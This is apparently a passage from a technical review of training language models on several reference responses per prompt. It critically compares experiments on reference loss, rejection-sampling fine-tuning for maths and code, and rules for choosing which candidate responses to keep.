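Best-of-16 reward on Gold probably dropped because the reference responses came from weaker models. According to Amin and colleagues, small open models such as variants of Pythia wrote them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on more of these responses teaches it to imitate the weaker models more accurately, so a lower loss can come with worse answers. Most of the drop happened between one and two responses per prompt, and the reward then rose before falling again, so some of the movement is probably noise. Reward also fell on CodeContests, from 19.11 with one response to 18.16 with four, but the score from a model that rates text is a poor measure of whether a program works.

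### Programs that pass their tests

The researchers could check quality better on CodeContests because they could run the generated programs. Pass@16 was 14% with one response per prompt and 17% with two. They take this increase as a sign that the lower loss can carry over to practical performance. With four responses, pass@16 was 13%, a result they report in the appendix.

The test set has 100 problems, so the models solved 14, 17 and 13 of them. Even if the two-response model solved the same 14 problems as the single-response model and three others, that difference would be unremarkable. If either model were equally likely to be the only one to solve each of those three problems, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time.

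Pass@1 uses more of the data because it averages over all 1,600 sampled programs. It was 4.19% (67 correct programs) when training used one response per prompt and 4.13% (66) when it used two. Pass@4 rose from 7.57% to 8.72% with the second response. These results are compatible with a modest benefit from a second response, no effect, or a small loss. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a larger test set and several training runs.

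### More valid answers or less repetition?

Every run had the same number of steps, so models trained on fewer responses per prompt went through their data more often. On Gold, training on one response per prompt uses 800 pairs and training on 16 uses 12,800, so the single-response model trained on each pair 16 times as often.

This arrangement could make the benefit of extra responses look larger than it is. The single-response model gets more passes through its data, and reference loss is the measure that repetition is most likely to worsen. Reference loss rose with repetition in the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, which also held the number of updates constant, and the same effect could raise the loss of the single-response models here. Amin and colleagues call the arrangement conservative because of the extra passes, which would be true if those passes helped.

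Repetition also contributes to the harm that single-response training can do. A developer with 800 prompts and a fixed number of training steps would get a better reference loss by adding responses. But the developer could also just stop training earlier, which requires no extra responses. A fair comparison would require training each model until its loss on separate validation prompts stopped improving, then comparing the models at their best points. The researchers set aside 64 validation prompts for Gold, but their description of the training does not mention early stopping.

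Kopiczko and colleagues also show that a model with lower loss on reference text can give much worse answers. In their experiments, benchmark scores improved while held-out loss rose, and they conclude that held-out loss is not a reliable guide to reasoning performance. Their larger datasets added new prompts rather than extra responses to old ones, and their tasks needed long solutions, so the finding may not apply to short instructions.

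### Paraphrases and near-duplicate responses

The MOSAIC-1K experiment gives some indication of how much the variety of responses matters. The benchmark's 1,000 items each contain 16 prompt-response pairs and are divided equally among code, reasoning, creative writing and advice. The researchers trained on 860 items and tested on 100.

| Training data for each item | Pairs | Reference loss | Gain over one pair | Coverage |
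|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one response | 1 | 1.691 | – | 0.707 |
| One wording, four responses | 4 | 1.622 | 0.069 | 0.713 |
| Four wordings, distinct responses | 4 | 1.616 | 0.075 | 0.712 |
| Four wordings, near-duplicate responses | 4 | 1.630 | 0.061 | 0.714 |
| Four wordings, four responses to each | 16 | 1.566 | 0.125 | 0.715 |

Amin and colleagues conclude that paraphrased prompts can replace extra responses only when they come with distinct answers. They describe the near-duplicate version as substantially weaker, but it achieved about four fifths of the gain of the distinct-response version (0.061 out of 0.075) and had slightly higher coverage. The 0.014 difference in loss comes from 100 test items with no reported repeat runs, so it could be partly noise.

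Going from four pairs per item to 16 lowered the loss by another 0.05 to 0.06, a much larger effect than using distinct responses had. This fits the idea that most of the benefit comes from having more text and repeating it less. Near-duplicate responses add few new modes, but their differences in wording can still make it harder for a model to memorise exact text.

The near-duplicate version also varied the prompts, so the new wordings may have produced some of its gain. A version with one wording and four near-duplicate responses would separate the two effects. The near-duplicates may also have differed more than true near-duplicates would, because MOSAIC-1K is meant to contain responses that differ in substance. In that case, the experiment would underestimate the value of distinct answers.

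It is also unclear how distinct the dataset's responses are. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all of them. An automatic check confirmed their number, length and format, but only four of the 1,000 items were then audited for substance. In one published example, the prompt requires finding the median of two sorted lists in logarithmic time, and four programs are presented as different algorithms. Two of them run the same binary search on the shorter list, with different variable names. A third copies parts of the lists at each step, so it takes linear time and doesn't meet the requirement.

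In another example, the prompt is a request for the yearly revenue of Japan's vending machines. The fourth response estimates it by one method but ends by "combining the four methods", three of which appear only in the other responses. A model trained on that response would learn to refer to calculations it hasn't made.

Even without such errors, a model wrote the four responses to be different, so they are not a random sample of the answers people would naturally give. Reference loss on MOSAIC-1K therefore measures fit to a deliberately varied collection, in which unusual answers may be far more common than in ordinary use.

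### The missing comparison with new prompts

None of the language-model experiments compares adding responses with adding prompts. On Gold, the obvious comparison would be between 800 prompts with two responses each and 1,600 prompts with one each. By the variance formula, the 1,600 prompts should do better. The results show that more training pairs lower the loss, but not that extra responses are a good way to get them.

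The experiments do not test the formula for the best $K$, because the researchers kept the number of prompts fixed and assigned no cost to responses. Under those conditions, the formula gives the largest available $K$ as the best. Loss kept falling up to 16 responses, which is consistent with the formula, but only the simulation tested the trade-off between prompts and responses. The test prompts also came from the training datasets, so the experiments provide no evidence about out-of-distribution generalisation.

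*Robust Length Prediction* (2026) varied the number of responses per prompt for a different task, training models to predict how long a language model's response to a prompt will be. The length varies between samples and is occasionally extreme, so a single sample is a noisy guide. The researchers kept the total number of samples fixed and took between 1 and 16 per prompt. On GSM8K, for example, they could use all 7,473 training prompts once or about 1,068 prompts seven times each.

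Their predictors trained on repeated samples matched or beat an earlier method trained on every prompt once. This suggests that repeated samples can be worth having even if that means using fewer prompts. But the earlier method differs in more than its data, so the result does not isolate the effect of repetition. Averaging several samples should also be unusually helpful here, because the task is to predict a single number that occasionally takes extreme values.

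In their survey experiment, Skobelev and colleagues varied the amount of data over a much wider range, from 8 answers to about 4.7 million for the General Social Survey. But they did this by repeatedly halving the whole pool, which changes the number of distinct prompts and the number of answers per prompt at the same time.

Amin and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October. Their code and data are public, so other researchers could add the runs with new prompts, early stopping and repeated seeds without rebuilding the experiment.

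## Do several solutions per problem help in mathematics and code?

Software can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests, so developers can easily get extra solutions by sampling many from a model and keeping the ones that work. In most experiments, training on these extra solutions raised accuracy on new problems of the same kind. But most of these experiments also increased the amount of training, so the variety of the solutions explains only part of the gain. Checking the answers seems to matter surprisingly little when the solutions are long.

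### How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

The standard method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to Meta's LLaMA models and GSM8K, which has 7,473 training questions with one human-written solution each. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the steps were:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the human solutions in the ordinary way.
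2. Sample 100 solutions to every training question from the tuned model, at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Discard solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation. An average of 53.3 per question remained.
4. Group the rest by the list of equations they contain, and keep one from each group. This left 5.25 per question, a count that seems to include the human solution.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the enlarged dataset.

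Step 4 counts two solutions as different unless their lists of equations match exactly. A solution with 3 + 4 = 7 therefore counts as different from one with 4 + 3 = 7, as do two solutions with the same equations in a different order. Yuan and colleagues did this on purpose, to teach the model that the order can change, so many of the 5.25 solutions may use the same method.

Step 3 can let through bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. This is rare when the answer is a number. Ni and colleagues inspected the solutions their model found for 100 GSM8K problems, and only three problems had any solutions with this flaw. It is more common in multiple-choice tasks. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the solutions that reached the right answer on a set of multiple-choice questions about dates.

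### Distinct solutions on GSM8K

Yuan and colleagues also pooled the samples from four models and removed duplicates again, leaving 12.8 distinct solutions per question. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test questions when the model attempts each question once and always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | Human solutions only | With its own samples | With samples from all four models |
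|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| Distinct solutions per question | 1 | 5.2 to 5.3 | 12.8 |

The training questions stayed the same, while the number of training pairs and the computation grew. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the largest pooled dataset took about 18 times as much computation as ordinary SFT.

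Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain from training on a model's own samples. When the researchers skipped step 4, which removes duplicates, the models trained on roughly ten times as many sampled solutions but reached about the same accuracy. Three of the four models did better with the duplicates removed. Extra copies of the same equations evidently added little, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

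The further gain from pooling is harder to interpret. Pooling added 7.6 points for the weakest model and only 0.6 for the strongest, although the number of distinct solutions rose by almost the same amount for both. The weakest model was now learning partly from stronger ones, so it may have benefited from better solutions as well as more varied ones. Weak models also have more room to improve.

A cleaner test used a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. Out of 100 attempts per question, it produced an average of 88.7 correct solutions, but only 2.78 distinct ones. Training on them barely changed its accuracy (54.6% before and 54.5% after), while adding smaller models' solutions raised it to 57.9%. Because the smaller models were weaker, the improvement is hard to attribute to a better teacher. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is a little under two points if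 the two models' errors are unrelated, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The smaller models' solutions did not help a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

The benefit of further sampling fell quickly. Three samples per question gave an average of 1.44 distinct solutions and raised accuracy by about two points. Doubling the number of samples from 50 to 100 added about 1.3 distinct solutions for the 7-billion-parameter model.

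Yuan and colleagues also checked whether training on varied solutions made the models' own solutions more varied. They sampled 100 solutions to each test question and counted the different lists of equations among the correct ones. Models trained on human solutions alone rarely produced more than eight for any question, while counts above ten were clearly more common after pooled training. Amin and colleagues found no such increase when they measured variety with embeddings. Both results can be true, because reordered equations count as variety here but would barely change an embedding. The pooled models also solved more problems, which gave them more correct samples that could differ.

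### Solutions from a much stronger model

Ho and colleagues generated extra solutions with a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and used those with the right final answer to fine-tune GPT-3 models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. They kept the questions fixed and increased the number of solutions per question from 1 to as many as 64.

For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, this raised single-attempt accuracy by about 26 points on MultiArith and 17 on SVAMP, two sets of arithmetic word problems. On SVAMP, training on one worked solution per question gave 12.7% accuracy, worse than the 20.7% from training on the answers alone. Training on up to 64 solutions per question gave 30.3%.

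These are the largest gains in this literature, but the experiment does not separate variety from quantity. The researchers filtered solutions only by their final answer, so the 64 solutions could include many near-copies, and the training set grew with the number of solutions. The gains also come from ordinary random splits, in which some test questions shared a template with training questions. When the researchers instead put whole templates in either the training or the test set, the models kept a meaningful part of their ability.

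A preliminary cost analysis in the same paper compared this approach with paying people to annotate more questions. The most cost-effective combinations always included several solutions per question. This fits the budget rule, because a model wrote the extra solutions cheaply.

### More problems solved in 100 attempts, but not in one

Ni and colleagues collected extra solutions during training instead of beforehand. At each step, their model sampled one program for every problem in the batch. If the program gave the right answer and was not a trivial variant of one already saved, they saved it for that problem. The model then trained on all the programs saved for that problem.

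The researchers kept the problems and the number of training steps fixed, but each step processed more solutions as the store of solutions grew. The table shows results for a 125-million-parameter model on validation problems from GSM8K.

| Training solutions | Stored per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 1 | 7.4% | 12.7% | 22.7% |
| Reference and correct samples | 1.76 | 7.6% | 16.5% | 32.3% |
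| The same, plus partially correct samples | 2.00 full, 1.36 partial | 7.5% | 17.5% | 35.0% |

A partially correct sample is the beginning of a program that gives the wrong final answer. The researchers kept the steps up to the last point where the program's variables had the same values as at some point in a known correct solution. The model trained on these steps and later tried to complete them, which also helped it find more full solutions.

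Pass@100 rose by more than 12 points in total, while pass@1 barely moved. A 2.7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with pass@100 rising from 35.5% to 44.5%. On the filtered version of MathQA-Python, the larger model's pass@80 rose from 27.6% to 36.2%. Reused templates can't explain that gain, because the filtered version shares no templates between training and validation.

Ni and colleagues expected first attempts not to improve, because they believe training on several solutions mainly makes samples more diverse. The share of unique programs among 100 samples rose from 20.8% to 30.5%, although this count includes wrong programs. But Yuan and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both found large gains on first attempts. Their models trained on many more extra solutions per problem, while Ni and colleagues' small model found only about one extra full solution per problem, even in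 the run that included partial solutions.

A change to the loss gives some evidence about variety. The method in the table adds up the loss of each stored solution, so each one pulls on the model equally. An alternative, called maximum marginal likelihood, adds up the probabilities first:

$$-\log \sum_{y \in B} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $B$ is the set of stored solutions for the problem. In the gradient of this loss, each solution's weight is its share of the total probability of the solutions in $B$. If the model already assigns the reference ten times the probability of the alternative, the reference gets ten elevenths of the weight, and training widens the gap.

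With this loss and only fully correct samples, pass@100 was 23.7%, hardly better than with the reference alone. So extra solutions in the data helped little unless the less likely ones also got enough weight. The comparison isn't perfect because the narrower model also found fewer solutions (1.48 per problem instead of 1.76).

The choice of checkpoint weakens the main result. Ni and colleagues measured every model at the point where its pass@1 was highest. With single-reference training, pass@100 had peaked much earlier and then fallen, a pattern Dang and colleagues later found too. When Ni and colleagues compared each method at its own peak, they saw no improvement in pass@50 or pass@100 from the extra solutions. Someone who plans to draw 100 samples could therefore do just as well by stopping single-reference training early.

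They suggest that the peak came before the model had found many extra solutions. If so, solutions collected beforehand might raise the peak, but this experiment did not test that.

### More problems or more solutions for reasoning models?

More recent datasets contain reasoning traces that can run to thousands of tokens, often written by models such as DeepSeek-R1. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared adding problems with adding solutions per problem for data of this kind. They used DeepSeek-R1 to generate responses for seven datasets of mathematics and code problems, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each. The smallest dataset had 36,000 problems with one response each. The largest had 2.2 million responses to about 383,000 problems, or nearly six per problem on average.

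They then fitted an equation to the seven results:

$$\text{accuracy} = a \log_2(\text{problems}) + b \log_2(\text{responses per problem}) + c$$

The estimates were $a$ = 4.8 and $b$ = 2.6, which the researchers take to mean that adding problems helps more. They scaled both variables to the same spread before fitting, so we can't use the coefficients to directly compare doubling the problems with doubling the responses. The first four datasets all had one response per problem, and both quantities grew after that. Seven points are also very few for fitting three parameters. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the variance formula, but this regression only weakly supports it.

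The last two datasets make a more useful comparison because they had similar sets of problems, but the final one had nearly twice as many responses per problem. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, rose from 41.3% to 49.3%, averaged over 64 samples per problem. The model trained on the final dataset also scored higher after every epoch on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

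Liu and colleagues trained every model until its accuracy levelled off, after five or six epochs. This addresses the main objection to Amin and colleagues' experiment, where single-response models may have trained for too long. The model with fewer responses had stopped improving, so more passes over the same data would probably not have closed the gap. But the result does not show whether the extra traces helped because they used different methods or just because they were new text.

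The researchers removed training examples that shared nine consecutive words with any test problem, so the test problems were new, though of the same broad kind as the training data. Later reinforcement learning erased much of the advantage from better SFT data. Their models trained on the fifth and seventh datasets differed by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and by 1.6 points afterwards.

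*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tests the trade-off more directly by holding the number of sampled traces at about 64,000 while varying the number of problems, from 500 with 128 samples each to 16,000 with four each. Training used only the traces with correct answers, and accuracy was "remarkably insensitive" to the number of problems.

This result is surprising because, if prompt-level and response-level variance were equal, the variance formula would give the 500-problem dataset about 26 times the training-loss variance of the 16,000-problem one. Accuracy after training evidently did not follow that variance. The experiment used at least four samples per problem, so it doesn't show how one trace for each of 64,000 problems would compare.

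*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) also found that a dataset can work well without a wide range of questions. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments on mathematics, code and science data, generally fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 question-answer pairs for each strategy. A dataset of that size with 16 answers per question would have only about 2,000 questions.

They recommend sampling several answers per question to enlarge a dataset at least 16-fold, and attribute the resulting gains to the larger dataset. Drawing questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16 sources, so the quality of the sources mattered more than the diversity of the questions.

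### Repeating old traces or adding new ones

A developer can also repeat existing traces instead of generating new ones. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating traces works better than using new ones when the number of updates is fixed, but they also found that new traces still help when training lasts longer. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on mathematics solutions from two teacher models, Qwen3-8B and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives single-attempt accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

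| Traces × epochs | Updates | Accuracy, 8B teacher | Accuracy, 0.6B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 × 1 | 6,400 | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 1,600 × 4 | 6,400 | 22.1% | 6.9% |
| 400 × 16 | 6,400 | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| 25,600 × 1 | 25,600 | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| 1,600 × 16 | 25,600 | 35.5% | 20.8% |

With 6,400 updates, 16 passes over 400 traces did much better than one pass over 6,400. But at 16 passes, quadrupling the number of traces from the stronger teacher raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% and pass@k from 55.0% to 66.6%. More traces from the weaker teacher barely changed accuracy, so their quality limited what the model could gain.

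On GPQA, repetition may have helped almost entirely by making Olmo finish its responses more often. Overall accuracy was 13% after one epoch on 51,200 general-purpose examples and 40% after 16 epochs on 3,200, but accuracy among finished responses was about the same (43% and 41%). The questions that the one-epoch model finished may have been easier, so this comparison could hide some real improvement.

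None of these experiments varied the number of traces per problem, but they suggest how a test of extra solutions could mislead. If the number of updates is fixed and small, each added trace means fewer passes over the others, and the model may not learn to complete its answers. Extra solutions could then look harmful when the model only needed more training. Liu and colleagues, who also found gains up to about the fifth epoch, trained for longer, so their results are a better guide to the value of extra traces.

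### Variety, quantity or filtering?

For long traces, the filtering step in rejection sampling has added little. Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways to verify or filter answers, and none improved performance significantly. Kopiczko and colleagues split the Qwen3-8B teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right, then trained Olmo on each group separately. After 16 epochs at 6,400 updates, the model trained on traces with wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, while the model trained on traces with right answers scored 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4%.

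Wrong answers are unlikely to be better training data in themselves. The researchers point out that the traces with wrong answers probably come from harder problems, and a failed attempt at a hard problem may still be useful for training. The two groups contain different problems, so the experiment doesn't show that a wrong trace is as good as a right one for the same problem.

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, fine-tuned models on examples that join selected wrong attempts, a prompt to reflect, and a correct solution. They report better results than with ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on several mathematics benchmarks, particularly on hard problems with long solutions. Discarding wrong attempts can therefore waste useful data, although these examples also teach a model to correct itself, which wrong attempts alone may not do.

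Filtering out duplicates has more support. Ni and colleagues report that performance fell sharply in early tests when they left trivial variants in the store. A model that samples its own training data tends to repeat itself, and without a filter those repetitions would dominate the next round of training.

For short solutions to word problems, variety is the better-supported explanation for the gains, because near-copies added little and a 33-billion-parameter model improved only with other models' solutions. For long reasoning traces, the amount of training and the number of good traces explain more of the results than variety does. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that SFT on such traces may mainly bring out abilities the pretrained model already has. That would explain why 500 problems could be enough and why a trace with a wrong answer can still help.

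The evidence for programming is weaker. The programs in Ni and colleagues' work are short sequences of arithmetic, and Amin and colleagues' CodeContests test was too small to show a benefit. The LiveCodeBench results are the best sign that extra solutions help with real programming problems, but they measure only first attempts. To find out whether different algorithms matter, researchers would need to train one model on distinct programs and another on the same number of near-duplicates, using the same problems and number of updates, and compare their pass@1 and pass@k.

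## Which responses should be kept, and when do several do harm?

A developer who generates 64 candidate responses to a prompt but trains on only 16 must choose which to keep. Amin and colleagues compared four rules for keeping $K$ of $N$ candidates:

- Random choice keeps $K$ candidates without regard to their content.
- Highest-reward choice keeps the $K$ candidates that a reward model scores highest.
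- Most-diverse choice keeps a set that covers the range of the candidates, judged by the similarity of their text embeddings.
- Mixed choice weighs reward and coverage together, using an algorithm called GRADES.

Only choosing responses at random leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged. The other three rules change the mixture that the model learns to imitate, which can be harmful or what the developer wants.

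### Random choice and the modes it misses

Choosing responses at random preserves the candidate distribution because the choice doesn't depend on what the candidates contain. If the generator writes answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, each kept response has a 70% chance of being A, whatever $K$ and $N$ are.

A small random sample can still miss a mode. With three equally common modes and four kept responses, at least one mode is missing 56% of the time. These omissions average out across many prompts, but they make the training gradient noisier.

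If the modes were known, a developer could use stratified sampling, which keeps responses from each mode in proportion to its share. In the A/B example, ten kept responses would always be seven As and three Bs. Amin and colleagues prove that this removes all of the gradient variance between modes but none of the variance within them, so the benefit depends on how much of the variance is between modes. If 10% is, 16 stratified responses give about the same gradient variance as 18 random ones.

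Real responses don't come with mode labels. Small values of $K$ are also a problem, because two responses cannot have a 70/30 split. A rule that requires one A and one B gives a 50/50 mixture, so a model that learned this mixture perfectly would be over-dispersed relative to the original 70/30 target.

### How highest-reward choice can converge on one mode

The simulation described earlier, with three equally likely modes, used a reward that was highest at the centre of the middle mode, although answers from the outer modes were just as valid. Answers from the middle mode nearly always outscore the others. Using the binomial distribution, the chance that the top four answers all come from the middle mode is about 26% with 8 candidates and 99.8% with 32.

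A larger pool therefore makes the bias worse, as the researchers found when they increased the pool from 8 to 128 candidates. With 32 candidates, the average gradient from choosing the highest-reward candidate was negatively aligned with the correct gradient, so a small training step using it would raise the loss on the true distribution.

The theorem mentioned earlier, that the expected gradient approaches that of one dominant mode as the pool grows, needs an assumption about the upper tail of the rewards. Let $S_m(t)$ be the chance that a response from mode $m$ scores at least $t$. One mode, $m^*$, must dominate all the others at high scores, so that for some $\gamma > 0$ and every sufficiently high $t$,

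$$S_m(t) \le S_{m^*}(t)^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, for example, a score that 1% of the dominant mode's responses reach is one that at most 0.01% of any other mode's responses reach. If $K$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the kept responses come from further and further up the tail, and the chance that they all belong to $m^*$ approaches 1. (The proof also assumes that gradients are bounded and that the top-scoring responses in $m^*$ have the same average gradient as the rest of that mode.)

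A mode can take over even when another has a higher average reward. Suppose merge sorts average a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and quicksorts average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve, about 1 quicksort in 740 scores above 6, compared with 1 merge sort in 3.5 million. Quicksorts would therefore make up almost all of the top scorers in a large enough pool, despite being worse on average.

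The assumption is strong, and some ordinary rewards don't satisfy it. If the two methods are equally common and quicksorts are half as likely as merge sorts to reach any high score, about one third of the kept set will be quicksorts, however large the pool is. Choosing the highest-reward programs then favours merge sorts but does not converge on one mode. With a pass/fail test, all the correct programs tie. A developer who breaks the ties at random keeps each method in proportion to how often the generator writes a correct version of it, so the rejection sampling described earlier need not cause this kind of collapse.

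The theorem also has little bearing on keeping 16 of 64 candidates, as in one of the experiments below, because those 16 are the top quarter of the pool, not its extreme tail.

### How GRADES balances reward and coverage

GRADES chooses responses one at a time for each prompt:

1. It rescales the candidates' reward scores so that the lowest is about 0 and the highest about 1. The result for candidate $i$ is its quality, $q_i$.
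2. It can discard all but a chosen number of top-scoring candidates. The remaining pool is $\mathcal{U}$.
3. It computes a similarity $S_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, for every pair of candidates in the pool.
4. It repeatedly adds the candidate that most increases an objective $F$, until it has $K$ responses.

For a kept set $\mathcal{S}$, the objective is

$$F(\mathcal{S}) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{U}} q_i^{\alpha} \max_{j \in \mathcal{S}} \left[ q_j^{\alpha} S_{ij} \right]$$

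Each candidate in the pool contributes according to how well the best-matching kept response represents it. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much reward influences which responses are kept, and setting it to 0 gives the most diverse selection.

Suppose a pool contains seven merge sorts and three quicksorts, with similarity 1 between programs of the same kind and 0.2 between programs of different kinds. When $\alpha = 0$, keeping one merge sort gives an objective of 7 + 3 × 0.2 = 7.6, while keeping one quicksort gives 4.4, so GRADES takes a merge sort first. A second merge sort would add nothing to the objective, but a quicksort would add 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so GRADES takes a quicksort next and then has both methods.

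A trivial difference in reward can remove the incentive to cover a second method. Suppose every merge sort scores 0.91 and every quicksort 0.90. The rescaling in step 1 turns these scores into qualities of about 1 and 0, so with $\alpha$ above 0 a quicksort adds nothing to the objective. Scores within each mode normally vary much more than this, but the example shows that a rule can include a diversity term and still drop a valid mode.

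The greedy procedure has a guarantee because $F$ is submodular, meaning that a given response adds less as the kept set grows. If a submodular objective never falls as responses are added, choosing the best next response each time reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. The guarantee applies to $F$, a surrogate for what the developer wants, and does not cover the trained model's loss. It also does not ensure that every mode appears. In the example with $\alpha = 0$, the highest possible value for two responses is 10, and two merge sorts would reach 76% of it without a quicksort.

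Connecting the surrogate to training requires a further assumption, that responses with similar embeddings have correlated gradients. If the gradients of $K$ kept responses have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent responses. With a correlation of 0.2, sixteen responses are worth only four, so choosing less correlated ones could help considerably. But embeddings may miss differences between algorithms, as noted earlier. Amin and colleagues suggest comparing execution traces or test results for code instead, and using random choice when no reliable measure of similarity is available.

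### Results on instructions and programming problems

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Gold, the instruction dataset, with each rule. These are the results for 16 of 64 candidates per prompt.

| Rule | Reference loss | Diversity | Best-of-16 reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.441 | 0.287 | 8.30 | 0.803 |
| Highest reward | 1.483 | 0.240 | 11.15 | 0.796 |
| Most diverse | 1.446 | 0.333 | 8.43 | 0.805 |
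| Mixed | 1.449 | 0.286 | 9.28 | 0.807 |

Keeping the highest-reward responses gave the narrowest model and the worst fit to the references. At every $K$ from 1 to 16, the loss was 0.037 to 0.047 higher than with randomly chosen responses, as expected if the selection introduces a bias that averaging over more responses does not remove. Training on sixteen high-reward responses per prompt gave a loss between those for four and eight random ones.

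Choosing responses at random and choosing the most diverse ones gave almost the same loss. Random choice had slightly lower loss with 8 or 16 responses, and most-diverse choice with 2 or 4, but the gaps were at most 0.005, so these results don't establish that either fits the references better. Most-diverse choice produced clearly more varied output than random choice with 16 responses, but less varied output with 2 (0.272 against 0.308).

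The model's best answers were better when it was trained on fewer responses per prompt. Keeping only the highest-reward response to each prompt gave a best-of-16 reward of 13.04, the highest in the experiment, while keeping the top sixteen gave 11.15. The most obvious reason is that the added responses are worse than the best one. A developer who wants a good assistant and doesn't need to reproduce Gold's mixture of answers, many of them from weak models, could reasonably keep only the best response.

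The same reward model chose the training data and scored the output, so the fine-tuned model may partly have learned to produce what that reward model scores highly. A second reward model ranked the 18 Gold runs in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94), but both belong to the Skywork-V2 series and may make the same errors.

The trade-off between reward and diversity was uneven as $\alpha$ increased. With eight responses per prompt, best-of-16 reward rose from 6.63 at $\alpha = 0$ to 9.48 at 0.25, then fell to 7.81 at 2, and was 10.40 with reward alone. Amin and colleagues interpret the sweep as showing that a higher $\alpha$ generally increases the pull towards reward, but reward mostly fell between 0.25 and 2.

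The pattern on CodeContests, the set of programming problems, was different.

| Rule | Loss, K = 2 | Diversity, K = 2 | Pass@16, K = 2 | Pass@16, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.712 | 0.323 | 17% | 13% |
| Highest reward | 0.719 | 0.362 | 19% | 15% |
| Most diverse | 0.713 | 0.307 | 16% | 15% |
| Mixed | 0.716 | 0.372 | 13% | 12% |

Keeping the highest-reward responses led to the most solved problems at $K = 2$, but only two more than keeping random ones. It was also ahead by one problem at $K = 1$ and by two at $K = 4$. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but all three comparisons use the same test problems.

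Highest-reward choice also gave more varied samples than random choice, the opposite of the result on Gold. The reward model may not consistently give one kind of program higher scores, and the theorem's assumption would then fail here. Another possible explanation is that the embeddings measured differences in wording or layout instead of method. Most-diverse choice produced the least varied samples at $K = 2$, and mixed choice solved the fewest problems at both values of $K$, so selecting for coverage showed no sign of helping with programming.

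Training on only the highest-scoring program for each problem gave a pass@4 of 8.74%, almost the same as training on two random programs per problem.

### Do responses to the same prompt interfere?

Fan and colleagues argued at ACL 2026 that several reference responses to one prompt interfere with each other during training. To prevent this, they put a distinct prefix before each response, so that the model no longer has to predict different responses from the same context.

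In the A/B example, responses of A and B pull the model in opposite directions, and under cross-entropy these pulls keep it at the correct 70/30 mixture. They aren't harmful in themselves, but they add noise, and they become a problem if the developer doesn't want a mixture or the model can't represent one.

If one prefix always comes before A and another always comes before B, the model can predict each answer with certainty. Its minimum loss then falls from 0.61 nats, the entropy of the 70/30 mixture, to zero. However, somebody must now choose a prefix whenever the model is used. Choosing between the two at random with equal probability produces a 50/50 mixture, so the developer can control which mode appears but must set the proportions separately.

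This works only if the prefix helps to predict the response. If a developer assigns prefixes at random, a model that fits the data perfectly will give the same mixture of responses after every prefix.

### Matching each solution to its own starting token

Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, let the model itself decide which prefix suits which response. Their prefixes are special tokens that open the model's reasoning, which they call global forking tokens because each is meant to start a different line of reasoning. (An ordinary forking token is a point in the middle of a solution where the next choice leads to a different approach.) Their method, set supervised fine-tuning, has two parts in each training step:

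1. The model computes the average loss of every reasoning trace after every starting token. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the pairing with the lowest total loss in which no two traces share a token.
2. The model trains on each trace after its assigned token.

Suppose trace A has a loss of 0.70 after token 1 and 0.80 after token 2, while trace B has losses of 0.60 and 0.90. Both traces have a lower loss after token 1. Pairing A with token 1 and B with token 2 gives a total loss of 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60, while pairing A with token 2 and B with token 1 gives 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing. Training then lowers the loss of those two pairs, which makes the same pairing more likely next time. In this way, small initial differences between tokens can grow into different styles of reasoning.

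Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with four traces each, using six starting tokens. Most models in this literature are much smaller, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Claude and GPT-OSS models. To save computation, the matching step used only the first 1,000 tokens of each trace.

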